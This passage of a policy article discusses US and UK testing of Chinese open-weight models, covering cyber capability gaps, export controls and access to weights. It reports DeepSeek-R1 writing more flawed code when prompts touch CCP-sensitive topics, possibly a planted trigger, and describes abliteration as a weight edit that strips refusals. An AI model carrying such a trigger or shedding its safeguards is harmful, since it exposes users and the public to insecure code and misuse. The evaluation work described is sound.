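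Testing Chinese models whose weights are public could help explain strange behaviour. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The result does not establish whether someone planted this behaviour or it emerged by accident in training. Studying the model's activations might at least reveal what it is responding to.

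### Objections to the comparisons

One Chinese objection concerns American motives. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of the think tank's report, and Huxiu reposted it. The journal's editors told readers that the supposed threats were ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China. They were criticising the think tank's proposals rather than CAISI's methods, but Lutnick's remarks make their suspicion understandable.

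CAISI later reported some results that favored Chinese models, which is evidence against the idea that it only wants to discredit them. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive. It also found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

The comparison of safeguards was uneven, though, because CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters. The results give a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers reason for caution, but they do not prove that Z.ai's own service is less safe than Anthropic's.

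Other testers have broadly confirmed the size of the gap in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On short tasks, both AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to maximize their performance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate from the research group Epoch AI for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

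In a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that officials can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. The report cites an unnamed American developer, which found in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

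### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never recall the copies or fix their safeguards, as UK AISI explains. Testing cannot reduce this risk. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. One method, called abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI's refusal tests cover only misuse through prompts, so they give a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

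Criminals may already be taking advantage of Chinese models whose weights are public. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had used a model run by its developer, the developer could at least have closed the attacker's account.

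Before publishing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot restricted the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). But anyone can download this model's weights too, and could try to restore the ability through further training.

### Where export controls can still reach

American export controls restrict what leaves the country and exclude published material, so they hardly apply to a Chinese model that anyone can download. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, but the company still published GLM-5.2.

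*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious chokepoint, because developers need it to train a model before they can publish the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. The November rule on chips in overseas data centres targets this kind of access. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which export controls on chips would do little to prevent.

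The government could also try to stop American developers from publishing weights, but this might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. According to another article in Just Security, shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

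In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. The former State Department official favours stronger export controls to cut off Chinese developers' access to chips, but also points to a different power, which the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The department could use the same power to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

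Such a ban would not recall the copies people already have. It could also hinder safety testing, because private evaluators often rent servers from cloud companies and might have nowhere to run a Chinese model unless the ban exempted testing. The official wants the government to publish test results before it restricts anything, partly because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to allies.

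### Who can inspect whose models

CAISI can examine every weight in GLM-5.2, alter the model and repeat a test years later. A Chinese institute cannot open an ordinary account with Anthropic, which also turned down the Chinese request in Singapore for access to Mythos Preview. Chinese researchers can download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, but it was clearly weaker than the company's closed GPT-5 in CAISI's 2025 tests. Chinese officials mostly have to rely on reports from American companies and Western institutes to judge how dangerous the best American models are.

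This difference comes from a Chinese strategy to attract users, not from an agreement. According to the House committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Openness benefits Chinese developers as well as foreign evaluators. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

They have not always used it. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own published assessment from AISI, according to Just Security.

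The opportunity for US testers to examine Chinese models with public weights may also be shrinking. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, and that the company said the model rivalled the best American ones. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but large companies that want to sell access to the model must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

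The Chinese government may impose limits of its own. Policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned in July that tighter rules could be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the best. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have to test them through whatever service remained open to foreigners, or ask Chinese companies for access, which they could refuse.
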